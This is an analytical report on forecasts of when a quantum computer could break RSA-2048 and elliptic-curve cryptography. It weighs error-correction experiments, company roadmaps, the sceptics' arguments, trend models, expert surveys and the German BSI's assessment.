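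Error-corrected runs of complete algorithms are still very small. The largest by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits encoded in 97 physical ones, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), and the team did not establish that the full computation was fault-tolerant. An attack on RSA-2048 needs about a hundred times as many logical qubits and billions of operations.

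### What companies promise for 2028 to 2030

IBM has the most detailed schedule. It plans to link several chips into a machine with at least 1,000 qubits by 2027, and to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, Starling, in 2029. Ars Technica's *IBM is now detailing what its first quantum compute system will look* (2025) gives Starling's target as 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. Even if Starling arrives on time, it won't be a CRQC. It could run roughly as many operations as Google's attack on elliptic curves requires, but it would have only a sixth of the logical qubits.

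QuEra is more ambitious. In June 2026, it and Amazon's cloud division set out a plan for fault-tolerant computing within two years (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*). In July, it promised thousands of error-corrected qubits by 2029 (Mitchell, 2026, *Quantum Computing Startup QuEra Says It Will Leapfrog Everyone*). That would be enough to attack RSA-2048 if the qubits were reliable and fast enough. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) describes 2028 as remarkably soon, since many people in the field think useful machines are five to ten years away.

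Google's timeline is vaguer. When it announced Willow, it was aiming for a machine with about a million qubits by the end of the decade, for around $1 billion. But Quantum Brief lists no date for that milestone on Google's official roadmap, or for the earlier milestone of a logical qubit that fails once in a million steps. Helios is already within a factor of about five of that failure rate.

Evidence from companies' past promises is mixed. Quantum Brief tracks 50 milestones from 21 companies and counts 27 as delivered, 2 as slipped and 21 as still to come. Excluding those still to come, the success rate is 93%. This rate is too generous because several entries, including Willow and Atom Computing's 1,180-atom array, date the promise to the day the company announced its success, so they could not have been counted as misses.

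Companies have been better at meeting targets for hardware than for usefulness. IBM planned a 1,121-qubit chip for 2023 and built it, then went back to smaller chips with lower error rates. In January 2024 QuEra promised error correction within two years and useful computations by 2026, according to Slashdot's *Quantum Computing Startup Says It Will Beat IBM To Error Correction*. In June 2026 QuEra's main goal was still about two years away, though its earlier and later roadmaps don't use identical terms.

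In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that the year's experiments had led him to take the roadmaps of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum more seriously. He also warned that some other companies have concentrated on selling a story to investors. This distinction is sensible, since a roadmap deserves more weight when the company publishes error rates that outsiders can compare with the plan.

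Ordinary engineering problems could stall progress and delay a CRQC by many years, even if the physics is sound. Superconducting chips have to stay within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and one refrigerator can't hold a million qubits with all their wiring. In August, IBM (2026) joined two cooling modules into a single cold space, the first step towards linking hundreds of chips. IBM expects each module to hold thousands of qubits by the time of Starling, so a million qubits would need a great many modules. Lavasani and colleagues attribute 36% of the remaining error on Helios to ions losing their state while they wait or move, and larger traps will involve more movement.

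### The case that noise will win

A few scientists think the obstacle is more fundamental. Their best argument concerns error correction's assumption that faults are mostly independent. Suppose each qubit fails once in a thousand rounds. A code that can repair three faults fails only when at least four happen together, and any particular four independent faults coincide about once in 10^12 rounds. But if an event that disturbs the whole block of qubits happens once every million rounds, the logical qubit will fail at least that often, however many qubits the code uses.

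The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that something like this is unavoidable. A code works by entangling its qubits, so that their joint state holds information that none of them holds separately. Kalai expects entangled qubits to suffer errors together. He also argues that noisy devices have too little computational power ever to reach the quality that good codes require.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubts that anyone could control all the continuous weights in a large quantum computer, since a thousand qubits have 2^1000 of them, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. He adds that the theorems about fault tolerance assume ideal conditions that real devices only approximate. His first objection is the weaker one, because nobody has to control the weights individually, just as nobody has to manage each of the 2^1000 possible outcomes to toss a thousand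 coins. The machine acts on one or two qubits at a time, and each error check turns a slight drift into either no error or a definite flip that the code can repair.

Correlated errors are a real problem, however. In a comment on Aaronson's December post, Gidney pointed to Google's tests of a simpler code that corrects only one type of error. On earlier chips, the code's error rate stopped falling at about one in a million rounds because high-energy events such as cosmic rays disturbed many qubits at once. Google changed the design of the superconducting layers to limit the damage, which lowered the minimum error rate to about one in 10 billion.

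That ten-thousandfold improvement suggests that the floor is an ordinary engineering problem, but it is still much too high. At one failure in 10 billion rounds, each run of Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 would have around 7,000 failures. Engineers have to lower the floor by roughly another factor of 100,000 or design the machine to survive the bursts in some other way.

Aaronson replies to the sceptics that circuits with around 100 qubits and thousands of operations have shown only familiar kinds of noise. He writes that each milestone makes him less inclined to think Kalai was right. Gidney agrees with him about where the field is going but thinks this argument is weak, because Willow's surface code failed about once in a thousand rounds. At that failure rate, it would have been very hard to detect a limit that stops errors from falling below one in a million.

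The Helios data push the limit lower. Lavasani and colleagues checked whether faults in different rounds were correlated, and found a significant correlation only between neighbouring rounds. Kalai's second claim, that hardware can't become good enough for codes to help, is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold improvement per step. But Gidney's caution still applies. The distance-7 tests ran for only 580,000 rounds in total, so a floor at one in a million would probably have caused at most one extra failure. The best error rate so far is still nearly ten orders of magnitude above the one Gidney's attack needs, and something unexpected could appear in that range.

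### Why has no quantum computer factored a large number?

A simpler objection is that quantum computers have still factored only tiny numbers with Shor's algorithm, which is more than thirty years old. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published records by matching them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog that barked three times, giving a factor of both 15 and 21.

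Their complaint is largely correct. Experimenters who report factoring larger numbers have often picked ones with factors that are easy to find, or used an ordinary computer to do the hard part first. Sometimes they have used the answer to simplify the circuit. A fair test would use random factors that the experimenters don't know. The problem was still present in March 2026, when Aaronson dismissed a method that supposedly needed only 5,000 qubits to break RSA-2048. It relied on an ordinary computer to calculate an exponentially long list of values in advance, which is possible only for small numbers.

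The hardware may still have progressed, because 21 is much harder to factor than 15, as Gidney has explained. Shor's algorithm multiplies by a starting number raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the number being factored. With 15 and a starting number of 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 1, 1 and then always 1. Multiplying by 1 does nothing, so the machine can skip all but two multiplications, and those two involve little more than rearranging and flipping bits. With 21 and a starting number of 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and never reach 1. Gidney calculated that the circuit for 21 needs about 2,400 two-qubit operations, over a hundred times as many as the one for 15.

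At today's error rates, qubits without error correction can run at most about 2,400 operations. With great effort, a team could perhaps factor 21 without using the known answer to simplify the circuit, but that would be little evidence that a machine could run billions of operations. The researchers capable of doing it are mostly working on logical (error-corrected) qubits. For a while, runs of Shor's algorithm on those will look less impressive than runs on uncorrected qubits.

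Aaronson compares the demand for a bigger factoring record to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. A bomb can't produce an explosion of any size below a critical mass, and error correction has a similar threshold. The analogy explains why a lack of records is weak evidence against the field, but it isn't evidence in favour, since a project that was going to fail would also have no explosion to show. Physicists in 1944 could measure how many neutrons each fission released, and the equivalent measurement today is how quickly logical errors fall as the error-correcting code grows.

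Factoring records may also come too late to be a useful warning. Doubling the length of the number to be factored multiplies the operations in Shor's algorithm by roughly eight. On Helios, one step up in code distance cut errors about twelvefold, so a computation could run about twelve times as long. If that continued, each step would allow more than enough extra operations for a doubling, and it takes only about nine doublings to get from 21, a 5-bit number, to the 2,048-bit numbers used in RSA-2048. The machine would also need many more logical qubits, which could slow progress considerably. But someone who waits for a quantum computer to factor a 100-bit number before replacing their encryption might not have much time left.

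### What would change minds

Gidney has said that a logical operation that fails only once in 10^12 attempts would convince him that the sceptics are wrong. At that level, ordinary failures would be so rare that an unexpected kind would stand out without any statistics. He sees a better than 90% chance that at least one group will get there before 2030. The best published failure rate for operations on Helios is about 7 in 100,000, so this requires a nearly hundred-million-fold improvement in about three years. That is more plausible than it sounds because errors fall exponentially with code size, but it would need much larger machines than any that exist now.

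A nearer test is whether errors keep falling by a similar factor at code distances 9, 11 and 13, including when many logical qubits compute together, with magic states and without discarding runs. Factoring 21 fault-tolerantly would be a stricter test than factoring 15, because it allows fewer shortcuts. A working Starling would be stronger evidence still. To finish 100 million operations reliably, it needs fewer than about one failure in 10^8 operations, which is well beyond any published experiment.

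The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be an error floor that neither larger codes nor better shielding lowered, especially if it appeared at a similar level in ions, atoms and superconducting circuits. These have very little in common physically, so a shared floor would be hard to blame on engineering. Kalai's theory would gain more support if errors became more correlated as the qubits became more entangled. A missed deadline would be much weaker evidence, because IBM could deliver Starling late, in 2032, and still show that Kalai was wrong about the physics.

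## What dates do trend models give?

Published trend models give dates from 2028 to the 2050s for a quantum computer large enough to break encryption. To calculate a date, a forecaster measures how fast quantum computers have been growing and assumes that the growth will continue. A simple calculation shows how a few assumptions can produce such a wide range of dates.

### Where the lines cross

Suppose that the best machine has 1,000 qubits and that breaking RSA-2048 takes a million. The number of qubits has to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If it doubles every 1.5 years, this takes 15 years, or until the end of 2041.

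The requirement may also fall in the meantime. If it halves every five years, hardware closes two-thirds of a doubling each year and better algorithms close another fifth. The general formula is:

years = log₂(qubits needed ÷ qubits available) ÷ (1 ÷ doubling time + 1 ÷ halving time)

The wait is now about 11.5 years, and the two lines meet in mid-2038 at around 200,000 qubits. If the requirement starts at 100,000 qubits, close to the figure for the Pinnacle design, the gap is less than seven doublings and closes in 2034, after about 7.7 years.

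The doubling time matters even more. In the 11.5-year case, a doubling time of one year cuts the wait to 8.3 years, and a doubling time of 2.5 years extends it to 16.6. The starting number of qubits is also debatable. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* put machines with relevant error rates at 100 to 1,000 qubits in May 2025, and starting from 100 would add almost four years.

The assumed fall in the requirement is cautious by historical standards, since the estimate for RSA-2048 fell more than twentyfold between 2019 and 2025. But Gidney sees no way to cut his figure another tenfold on the same kind of hardware, and the assumed halving every five years already cuts it fivefold over 11.5 years. The 2034 date relies on a growth rate for chips in general, but its requirement is for chips with long-range links, which may be slower to scale up.

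The calculation also leaves out error rates, running speed and the time it takes to turn many qubits into a working fault-tolerant computer. Qubit counts don't always grow steadily, either. *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains*, a report by Project Eleven, which works on quantum security for cryptocurrencies, notes that IBM's qubit counts fall after 2024 because the company returns to smaller, more accurate chips. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances by overcoming barriers to scaling.

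Public data may also become less complete. Babbush and colleagues expect companies and governments to disclose less as they approach a large machine. They also think latecomers could catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. A trend based on published machines could then miss the most advanced one.

### Sevilla and Riedel's model

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, estimated the growth rates from data instead of assuming them. They collected 52 machines announced between 2003 and the first half of 2020. Because a machine with many inaccurate qubits may be no closer to breaking encryption than a smaller, more accurate one, they combined the number of qubits and the error rate into an index, the "generalized logical qubit". It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and it allows fractions:

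generalized logical qubits = *N* ÷ [1 + 4 × log(√10 × *p* ÷ 10^−18) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ *p*)]²

Here *N* is the number of physical qubits and *p* is the error rate of two-qubit operations. 0.01 is the approximate threshold below which the surface code works, and 10^−18 is the error rate a logical qubit has to reach. If one operation in a thousand fails, the bracket equals 63, so each logical qubit needs 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. That number falls to 900 if one operation in ten thousand fails, and grows without limit as the error rate approaches 1%.

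Sevilla and Riedel put the threshold for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100 of these units, based on circuits that use two logical qubits per bit of the key. With one error per thousand operations, that is about 16 million physical qubits, not far from the 20 million that Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019.

Only 12 of the machines had error rates low enough for the index to be defined, too few for a trend. Sevilla and Riedel therefore extrapolated the number of qubits and the error rate separately, using 39 superconducting machines from 2007 onwards. For each measure, they kept only the machines that set a record and fitted a line on a logarithmic scale. They then combined the two lines to get the index.

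They used bootstrapping to see how much the answer depended on particular machines. They drew 39 machines at random from the original 39, allowing repeats, refitted the lines, and noted when the index passed 4,100. After a thousand draws, the median date was early 2050, and 90% of the dates fell between mid-2039 and mid-2058. The headline result, under 5% confidence that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039, comes from the early end of that range.

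These dates are based on little data, with only 11 record qubit counts and 6 record error rates in a typical draw. The dates came out much earlier when Sevilla and Riedel used only machines from 2014 onwards, and much later when they used all machines instead of just the record-setting ones. They wrote that this reduced their confidence in the main model.

They also checked whether the method could have predicted the index in past years. Nine of ten results fell inside the predicted 90% ranges, as expected. But the ranges were so wide that this was an easy test. With data up to 2018, for example, the top of the range for 2019 was about 60 times the bottom. None of the tests extended more than four years ahead, whereas the forecast for RSA-2048 extends two or three decades.

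### Why "under 5%" was not a probability

The 5% describes how much the date moves when the sample of past machines changes. It doesn't include the chance that growth won't be steadily exponential, because every draw assumes it will be. Sevilla and Riedel offered the ranges as a starting point for further thought, and said the ranges did not match their own beliefs about when the machine would arrive.

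The model's date could be too early because it combines the best qubit count with the best error rate, even if no single machine has both, and ignores how well the qubits are connected. It also assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially, which many engineers doubt. The date could also be too late, for example if there is a breakthrough or someone finds an attack that needs fewer computing resources.

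When a reader asked whether the 5% was meant as a calibrated estimate, Sevilla said no and gave a rough upper limit of about 10% by 2040. He was 95% confident that the model was basically right or that progress would be slower than it predicted, and in that case the chance was at most 5%. For the remaining 5% of cases, he assumed that the machine would certainly arrive. Adding 5% to 95% of 5% gives just under 10%, so about half of his limit comes from doubt about the model.

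### How often do technologies jump?

Sevilla also put the chance of a sudden breakthrough at 0.1% a year, or about 2% over twenty years. The yearly figure comes from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarises research by the group AI Impacts. The group searched 37 technological trends for events that brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. It found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a rate of about one jump per thousand years of each trend.

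This average is a poor guide to quantum computing. The group chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps, which makes the rate too high. But some trends cover thousands of years in which little changed, and most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology could be higher. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, used a less selective list of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He also estimated about 0.1% a year overall, but about 1% a year for technologies that have a large jump at some point. If quantum computing is one of those, the chance over twenty years is about 18%, compared with about 2% at the overall rate.

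Sevilla and Riedel plotted only superconducting machines, so their model would miss a rapid advance in neutral atoms or trapped ions. Similarly, someone who had plotted only the speed of ocean liners would have seen no sign that the record speed for crossing the Atlantic would roughly quadruple in 1919. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they had no effect on the record until that year, when they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

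Grace's definition of a jump, a century's worth of progress, also sets a very high threshold. The estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million to under a million, which is equivalent to less than seven years of hardware growth at one doubling every 1.5 years. That wouldn't count as a jump, but it is easily large enough to make a forecast wrong.

### How the 2020 model has fared

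Hardware has not improved faster than the model projected. At the end of 2025, IBM's Heron chip had 156 qubits and an error rate of 0.12%, which gives about 0.03 generalized logical qubits. The best machine of 2019 had 0.006, so the number grew about fivefold in six years. The model's median projection reaches 1 in early 2030, which would require another thirtyfold increase in about four years.

The comparison is more favorable if it combines the best qubit count and the best error rate from different machines, as the model does. No machine has both the 1,121 qubits of IBM's 2023 chip and Heron's error rate, but one that did would score about 0.24, close to the median path.

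The index was less successful at representing its intended milestone. Sevilla and Riedel used a score of 1 to stand for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, which they gave a less than 5% chance of arriving before 2026. No machine had reached that score by then. But in December 2024 Google showed that larger error-correcting codes reduce errors, using its Willow chip, which scored only about 0.02. This was possible because the demonstration didn't need a logical qubit as reliable as a score of 1 requires. Google did not compute with Willow's logical qubit, so the prediction arguably held, though narrowly.

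The model's treatment of the requirement has held up much less well. It kept the requirement at 4,100 units for decades, but Gidney's 2025 design needs about 900,000 physical qubits at one error per thousand operations, which is about 226 units. That is about 18 times lower, or just over four doublings of the index. On the median path, the index takes 20 years to go from 1 to 4,100, or about 1.7 years per doubling. With Gidney's requirement and the same hardware trend, the median moves from 2050 to about 2043, and the 5% date moves from 2039 to about 2035. This adjustment is rough and keeps the model's other weaknesses, but it shows that "under 5% before 2039" is out of date as a forecast.

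### Using company plans instead of past machines

Forecasters who extrapolate from companies' roadmaps get much earlier dates. In *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) took the qubit counts in each company's roadmap, assumed exponential growth between and beyond them, and divided by the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit. By this method, QuEra would be able to break RSA-2048 in 2028, the trapped-ion company IonQ in 2033 and IBM in 2034. Mejia and colleagues consider the roadmaps too optimistic, especially QuEra's.

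The calculator also assumes that the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit falls by 23% a year. For IBM, that number starts at 264 and would reach about 25 by 2034. Even the Pinnacle design, which relies on difficult long-range links, uses about 64. The 2034 date therefore depends on IBM keeping to its plan and on error correction becoming much more efficient.

Other models that rely on company plans give similar dates, as expected. *Brace for impact* (2025) compares roadmaps with resource estimates and puts the first plausible window at 2027 to 2033. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) estimate that the risk to RSA will pass 50% between 2029 and 2032. All of them have ties to EnQuanta, which sells products meant to resist quantum attack. In May, Project Eleven (2026) announced a baseline date of 2033, an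 optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042.

Even if companies keep to their roadmaps, their machines might be too small to attack RSA-2048 or Bitcoin's elliptic curve. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), several companies plan to have at least 100,000 physical qubits by the early 2030s, and each logical qubit currently takes about 250 to 1,000 physical ones. At those ratios, 100,000 physical qubits make only 100 to 400 logical qubits, and the attacks need more than 1,000.

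### Quantum Horizon

*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) combines a hardware trend with expert opinion. Its forecast, made in June, is for a machine that can break the 256-bit elliptic curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum, an easier target than RSA-2048. Both authors have held these currencies.

The engineering half is a more elaborate version of the crossover calculation. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Gershteyn and Alber give each a range and run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random. They assume that the best machine starts with about 1,000 to 1,200 qubits and that the number doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. The number of qubits required starts between 0.5 million and 320 million, the range of published estimates, and halves every 4 to 20 years. They also add a "readiness lag" of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and running a fault-tolerant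 machine of that size. The resulting dates centre near 2052.

Putting the middle of each range into the crossover formula gives 2054, close to the simulation's result. The table shows how that date changes when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Date at the favourable end | Date at the unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits needed | 0.5 million to 320 million | 2047 | 2061 |
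| Doubling time of hardware | 1 to 2.5 years | 2046 | 2061 |
| Readiness lag | 2 to 12 years | 2049 | 2059 |
| Halving time of requirement | 4 to 20 years | 2050 | 2055 |

The high end of the qubit requirement is hard to defend. It comes from a 2022 estimate for breaking the curve within an hour, but Babbush and colleagues have since described an attack that takes minutes and needs fewer than 500,000 qubits, so an engineer would build that design instead. The range also leaves out the neutral-atom designs from March, which are slower but need far fewer qubits.

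Gershteyn and Alber acknowledge that the readiness lag is an assumption, but some lag is realistic. IBM built its 1,121-qubit chip in 2023, and three years later no one has run a fault-tolerant computation on anything close to that many superconducting qubits. The starting number may also be too generous, because it comes from two machines built in 2023. The record they use had not grown by mid-2026, although even their slowest growth rate would have doubled it by then.

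The other half of the forecast comes from surveys of experts, whose answers centre near 2038 to 2040, more than a decade before the engineering estimate. Much of that gap comes from two inputs, the number of qubits required and the readiness lag. With a requirement of 500,000 qubits and no lag, the crossover formula gives 2040, about the same as the surveys.

Gershteyn and Alber give the surveys and the engineering estimate equal weight because they see no principled reason to prefer either. The combined forecast has two peaks, the later one from the engineering estimate. Its median, near 2046, falls in the dip between them, so they advise readers to look at the cumulative probabilities instead. These are about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

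The chance by 2035 depends almost entirely on how much weight the surveys get. It is about 8% if they get a quarter of the weight and about 24% if they get three-quarters. This implies that the surveys alone would give about 32% and the engineering estimate alone almost nothing. The engineering estimate is so low because the crossover formula puts the machine's arrival no earlier than the middle of 2035, even if every input takes its most favourable value. Gershteyn and Alber found that removing the readiness lag also hardly changes the chance by 2035. Their forecast for the next decade is therefore roughly the survey estimate multiplied by the weight the reader gives it.

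## What do surveyed experts expect?

Expert surveys make up half of Gershteyn and Alber's forecast and account for nearly all of its probability for the next decade. The best-known survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry. Michele Mosca, who devised Mosca's inequality, and Marco Piani have run the survey since 2019. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, puts the average probability of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

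### How answers become percentages

The main question has stayed the same since the first survey. Experts estimate the chance that someone will build a machine that can break RSA-2048 in a day or less. They give separate estimates for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, each time choosing one of seven answers from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

The answers cover unequal ranges of probability, and the middle one runs from 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani (2024) explain in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that this is because, with such a damaging event, a rise in the risk from under 1% to a few per cent matters more than a rise from just under 30% to just over it.

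The survey calculates the average twice. The "pessimistic" average uses the lowest probability in each answer's range, and the "optimistic" average uses the highest. "Optimistic" is meant from the viewpoint of people who want a quantum computer, so the higher figure is the more worrying one for anyone who relies on RSA.

| Answer | Lowest value | Highest value | Experts who chose it for the next 10 years, 2024 |
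|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose four experts answer "very unlikely", "unlikely", "neither likely nor unlikely" and "likely". Each answer covers a range of probabilities. The low ends of these ranges are 1%, 5%, 30% and 70%, which average 26.5%, and the high ends are 5%, 30%, 70% and 95%, which average 50%. If the experts had 3%, 10%, 50% and 80% in mind, the true average would be about 36%, but we couldn't work that out from their survey answers.

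The gap between the two averages reflects only the width of the probability ranges the experts chose, not how much they disagree. If four experts all chose the middle answer, the result would be 30–70% despite their complete agreement. If two chose "extremely unlikely" and two chose "extremely likely", the result would be 49.5–50.5%, even though they could hardly disagree more. The gap also doesn't allow for the chance that the experts are wrong as a group.

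The 2024 answers give a pessimistic average of 19% and an optimistic average of 34%. Both depend heavily on ten of the 32 experts, who chose the middle answer or higher and account for 92% of the pessimistic average and 76% of the optimistic one. The other 22 experts put the chance below 30%, and 15 of those put it below 5%.

### The edition of March 2026

The 26 experts in the newest edition were more evenly split. In a commentary on the report, Ivezic (2026), who runs a quantum consultancy, writes that 13 of them put the chance within ten years at about 50% or higher, including six who put it above 70%. Seven put it below 5%. For the chance within twenty years, 92% chose about 50% or higher, and nearly half chose "extremely likely". The averaged probability passes 50% between about 2036 and 2041, which fits the 2038 to 2040 that Gershteyn and Alber took from surveys.

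The experts cited Google's Willow experiment, progress with neutral atoms and Gidney's million-qubit estimate as reasons for optimism. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, listed the remaining obstacles for each kind of hardware, such as lost photons, poor links between superconducting chips and the slowness of neutral atoms. He considered these mainly engineering problems and expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

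Mosca and Piani also asked about secret research by governments, companies or criminals. Most of the 22 experts who answered thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% thought the shift could exceed three years. Mosca and Piani conclude that it is safer to assume the threat is closer than published research suggests.

That is sensible advice, but readers shouldn't simply subtract two years from the survey's dates. The main question is when someone will build the machine, whether or not the public finds out, so some experts may already have allowed for secret work. The panel is also poorly placed to judge how far such work has progressed. None of its members is based in China, which the experts consider the most likely challenger to North America within five years, and few work at the national laboratories that do classified research.

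### Why the estimate rose

The ten-year estimate is the highest in the survey's history. The table compares it with earlier editions, using the Global Risk Institute's *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* and Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*. The fifteen-year ranges for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from the published counts of answers.

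| Edition | Experts | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | nearly 50 | – | – |
| December 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31–55% |
| December 2023 | 37 | upper figure 31% | lower figure 33% |
| December 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 39–62% |
| March 2026 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The lower ten-year figure rose from 19% to 28% in the newest edition. Ivezic writes that it doubled from 14%, but Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 results confirms the 19% and lists 14% as the upper figure for five years.

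Part of the rise comes from a later deadline rather than from experts changing their minds. "Within ten years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 survey and about a year later in the next one. In the 2024 survey, the averages rose by 4 to 6 percentage points for each extra year between the ten-year and fifteen-year marks. The later deadline therefore explains about 4 points of the 9-point rise in the lower figure and about 6 points of the 15-point rise in the upper one.

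Changes in the panel may explain some of the rest. If the six most doubtful experts of 2024 had dropped out and everyone else had repeated their answers, the range would have risen from 19–34% to 23–42%. In that extreme case, the departures and the passing of a year would together account for most of the increase. Ivezic warns that two or three people choosing different answers could also move the averages noticeably, but with 26 experts, a move to the next answer up changes an average by at most 1.5 points, so three such moves can't explain much.

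In the 2024 edition, Mosca and Piani checked for this problem by separately examining the 14 people who had answered every survey since 2019. They compared forecasts for the same calendar year, such as a ten-year forecast from 2019 and a five-year forecast from 2024. The forecasts were roughly consistent across surveys, and more consistent among the 14 than in the whole panel. This suggests that some of the apparent swings in earlier years came from changes in who answered.

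The mood of the field may also affect experts' estimates. According to Ivezic, the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the next few did. Mosca and Piani attribute the later dip to a reassessment after the pandemic, when venture capital was scarcer and some research had paused. Less money can slow the work, so the lower estimates may have been reasonable. But a rise in the surveyed probabilities can then reflect confidence about funding as well as progress in the laboratory.

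### What the survey misses

The survey question describes a faster machine than many attackers would need. Gidney's million-qubit design would exceed the 24-hour limit by days, and so would the smaller designs published since. An expert who took the limit literally could give a low probability for 2036 and still expect a spy agency to be decrypting old messages by then.

Mosca and Piani also don't ask about elliptic-curve cryptography, which a smaller machine could break. The industry analyst David Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the focus on RSA-2048 now looks "materially misguided" for this reason. Asking the same question every year makes the results comparable, but Mosca and Piani could easily have added a second question about elliptic curves.

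The newest answers were also out of date by the time they appeared. The experts knew about Gidney's 2025 estimate, but the Pinnacle design, Google's attack on elliptic curves and Oratomic's design with about 10,000 atoms came out after the survey closed. Ivezic, who promotes his own benchmark, concludes that measurements of what machines can do are a better guide than an annual poll. Such measurements are more current, but to get a date from them, people have to assume how fast progress will continue, and that is also a matter of opinion.

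These omissions suggest that a CRQC could arrive earlier than the survey's dates. But the choice of experts may make those dates too early. Mosca and Piani invite leading quantum computing researchers, and people who consider the goal hopeless are unlikely to spend their careers on it. A growing share of the academics on the panel also have roles in companies.

Mosca and Piani also have a commercial interest, which they declare. Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, where Piani also works, which sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks. In their reports, they repeatedly warn organisations that they may face an "intolerable" risk. They published the full counts in the 2022 and 2024 editions, so readers can check the averages. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect their choice of experts and their advice.

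In 2024, four of the panel's 32 experts put the chance below 70% even within thirty years. One respondent gave no period a chance above 50%, expecting that in 20 to 25 years researchers would either have built the machine or understood what prevents it. Another put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years near zero, but added that progress could speed up very suddenly.

Some doubts concern funding rather than physics. In 2022 Simon Benjamin and Samuel Jaques thought a machine might be possible within 15 years, but questioned whether any government would pay for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, pointed out in 2024 that worldwide adoption of post-quantum cryptography would weaken the case for building a code-breaking machine. Sponsors might then prefer quantum computers designed to simulate physics, which would be less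 suited to factoring.

### The German government's assessment

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses a technical review instead of a poll. A team led by Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist at the Jülich research centre, assesses published hardware and algorithms and agrees on a conclusion. The January 2025 version of BSI's *The status of quantum computer development* concludes that a CRQC is likely within 16 years, or by about the start of 2041, assuming steady progress with superconducting chips or trapped ions. The team adds that unexpected advances could shorten the wait to less than a decade.

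The BSI's description of 16 years as a "conservative" estimate caused some confusion. John Mattsson, a cryptography specialist at Ericsson, took "conservative" to mean that cautious defenders should prepare for a machine by 2040 but cautious investors shouldn't count on one. Kaveh Bashiri of the BSI corrected him in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), an online discussion among cryptographers, explaining that the team meant a machine would exist within 16 years "with high probability". That is a stronger claim than the average answer in the Global Risk Institute's latest survey, which gives 51–70% by roughly the same date.

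Bashiri also answered Jensen Huang's remark that useful quantum computers were decades away. He argued that a government can run a code-breaking machine that would never make a profit, just as the United States ran the Apollo programme long before SpaceX made spaceflight a business, so it made sense for the BSI's date to fall at the early end of Huang's range.

The BSI's previous estimate was 20 years, and Bashiri names Willow as one of the main reasons for the change. In November 2023, Mattsson (2023), in *BSI Status of quantum computer development*, summarised an earlier version of the estimate as at least one decade and more likely two. Ivezic gives the estimate in the BSI's December 2025 update as 15 years, which is again about the end of 2040, so the main forecast date had hardly changed.

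The update also mentions that the wait could be only about ten years if codes that link distant qubits perform well in experiments. Daniel Apon, another participant in the discussion, complained that this line seemed disconnected from the rest of the summary. Two months later, the Pinnacle design used such codes to lower the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to below 100,000. That made the faster path more attractive, but the result was a calculation, and the BSI was waiting for success in experiments.

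The German study isn't a fully independent check on the survey, because Wilhelm-Mauch was also on Mosca and Piani's expert panel in 2022 and 2024.

### What individual researchers have said

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein expects a code-breaking machine much sooner than the average expert does. Replying to Bashiri in January 2025, he gave a 50% chance of a public demonstration of a quantum attack by 2032, and a 50% chance of the first secret attack by 2029. The three-year difference is his guess, which he admits is very uncertain, at how much faster attackers with large budgets could move. As evidence that such budgets exist, he cites 2014 press reports of a secret $80 million programme at the US National Security Agency.

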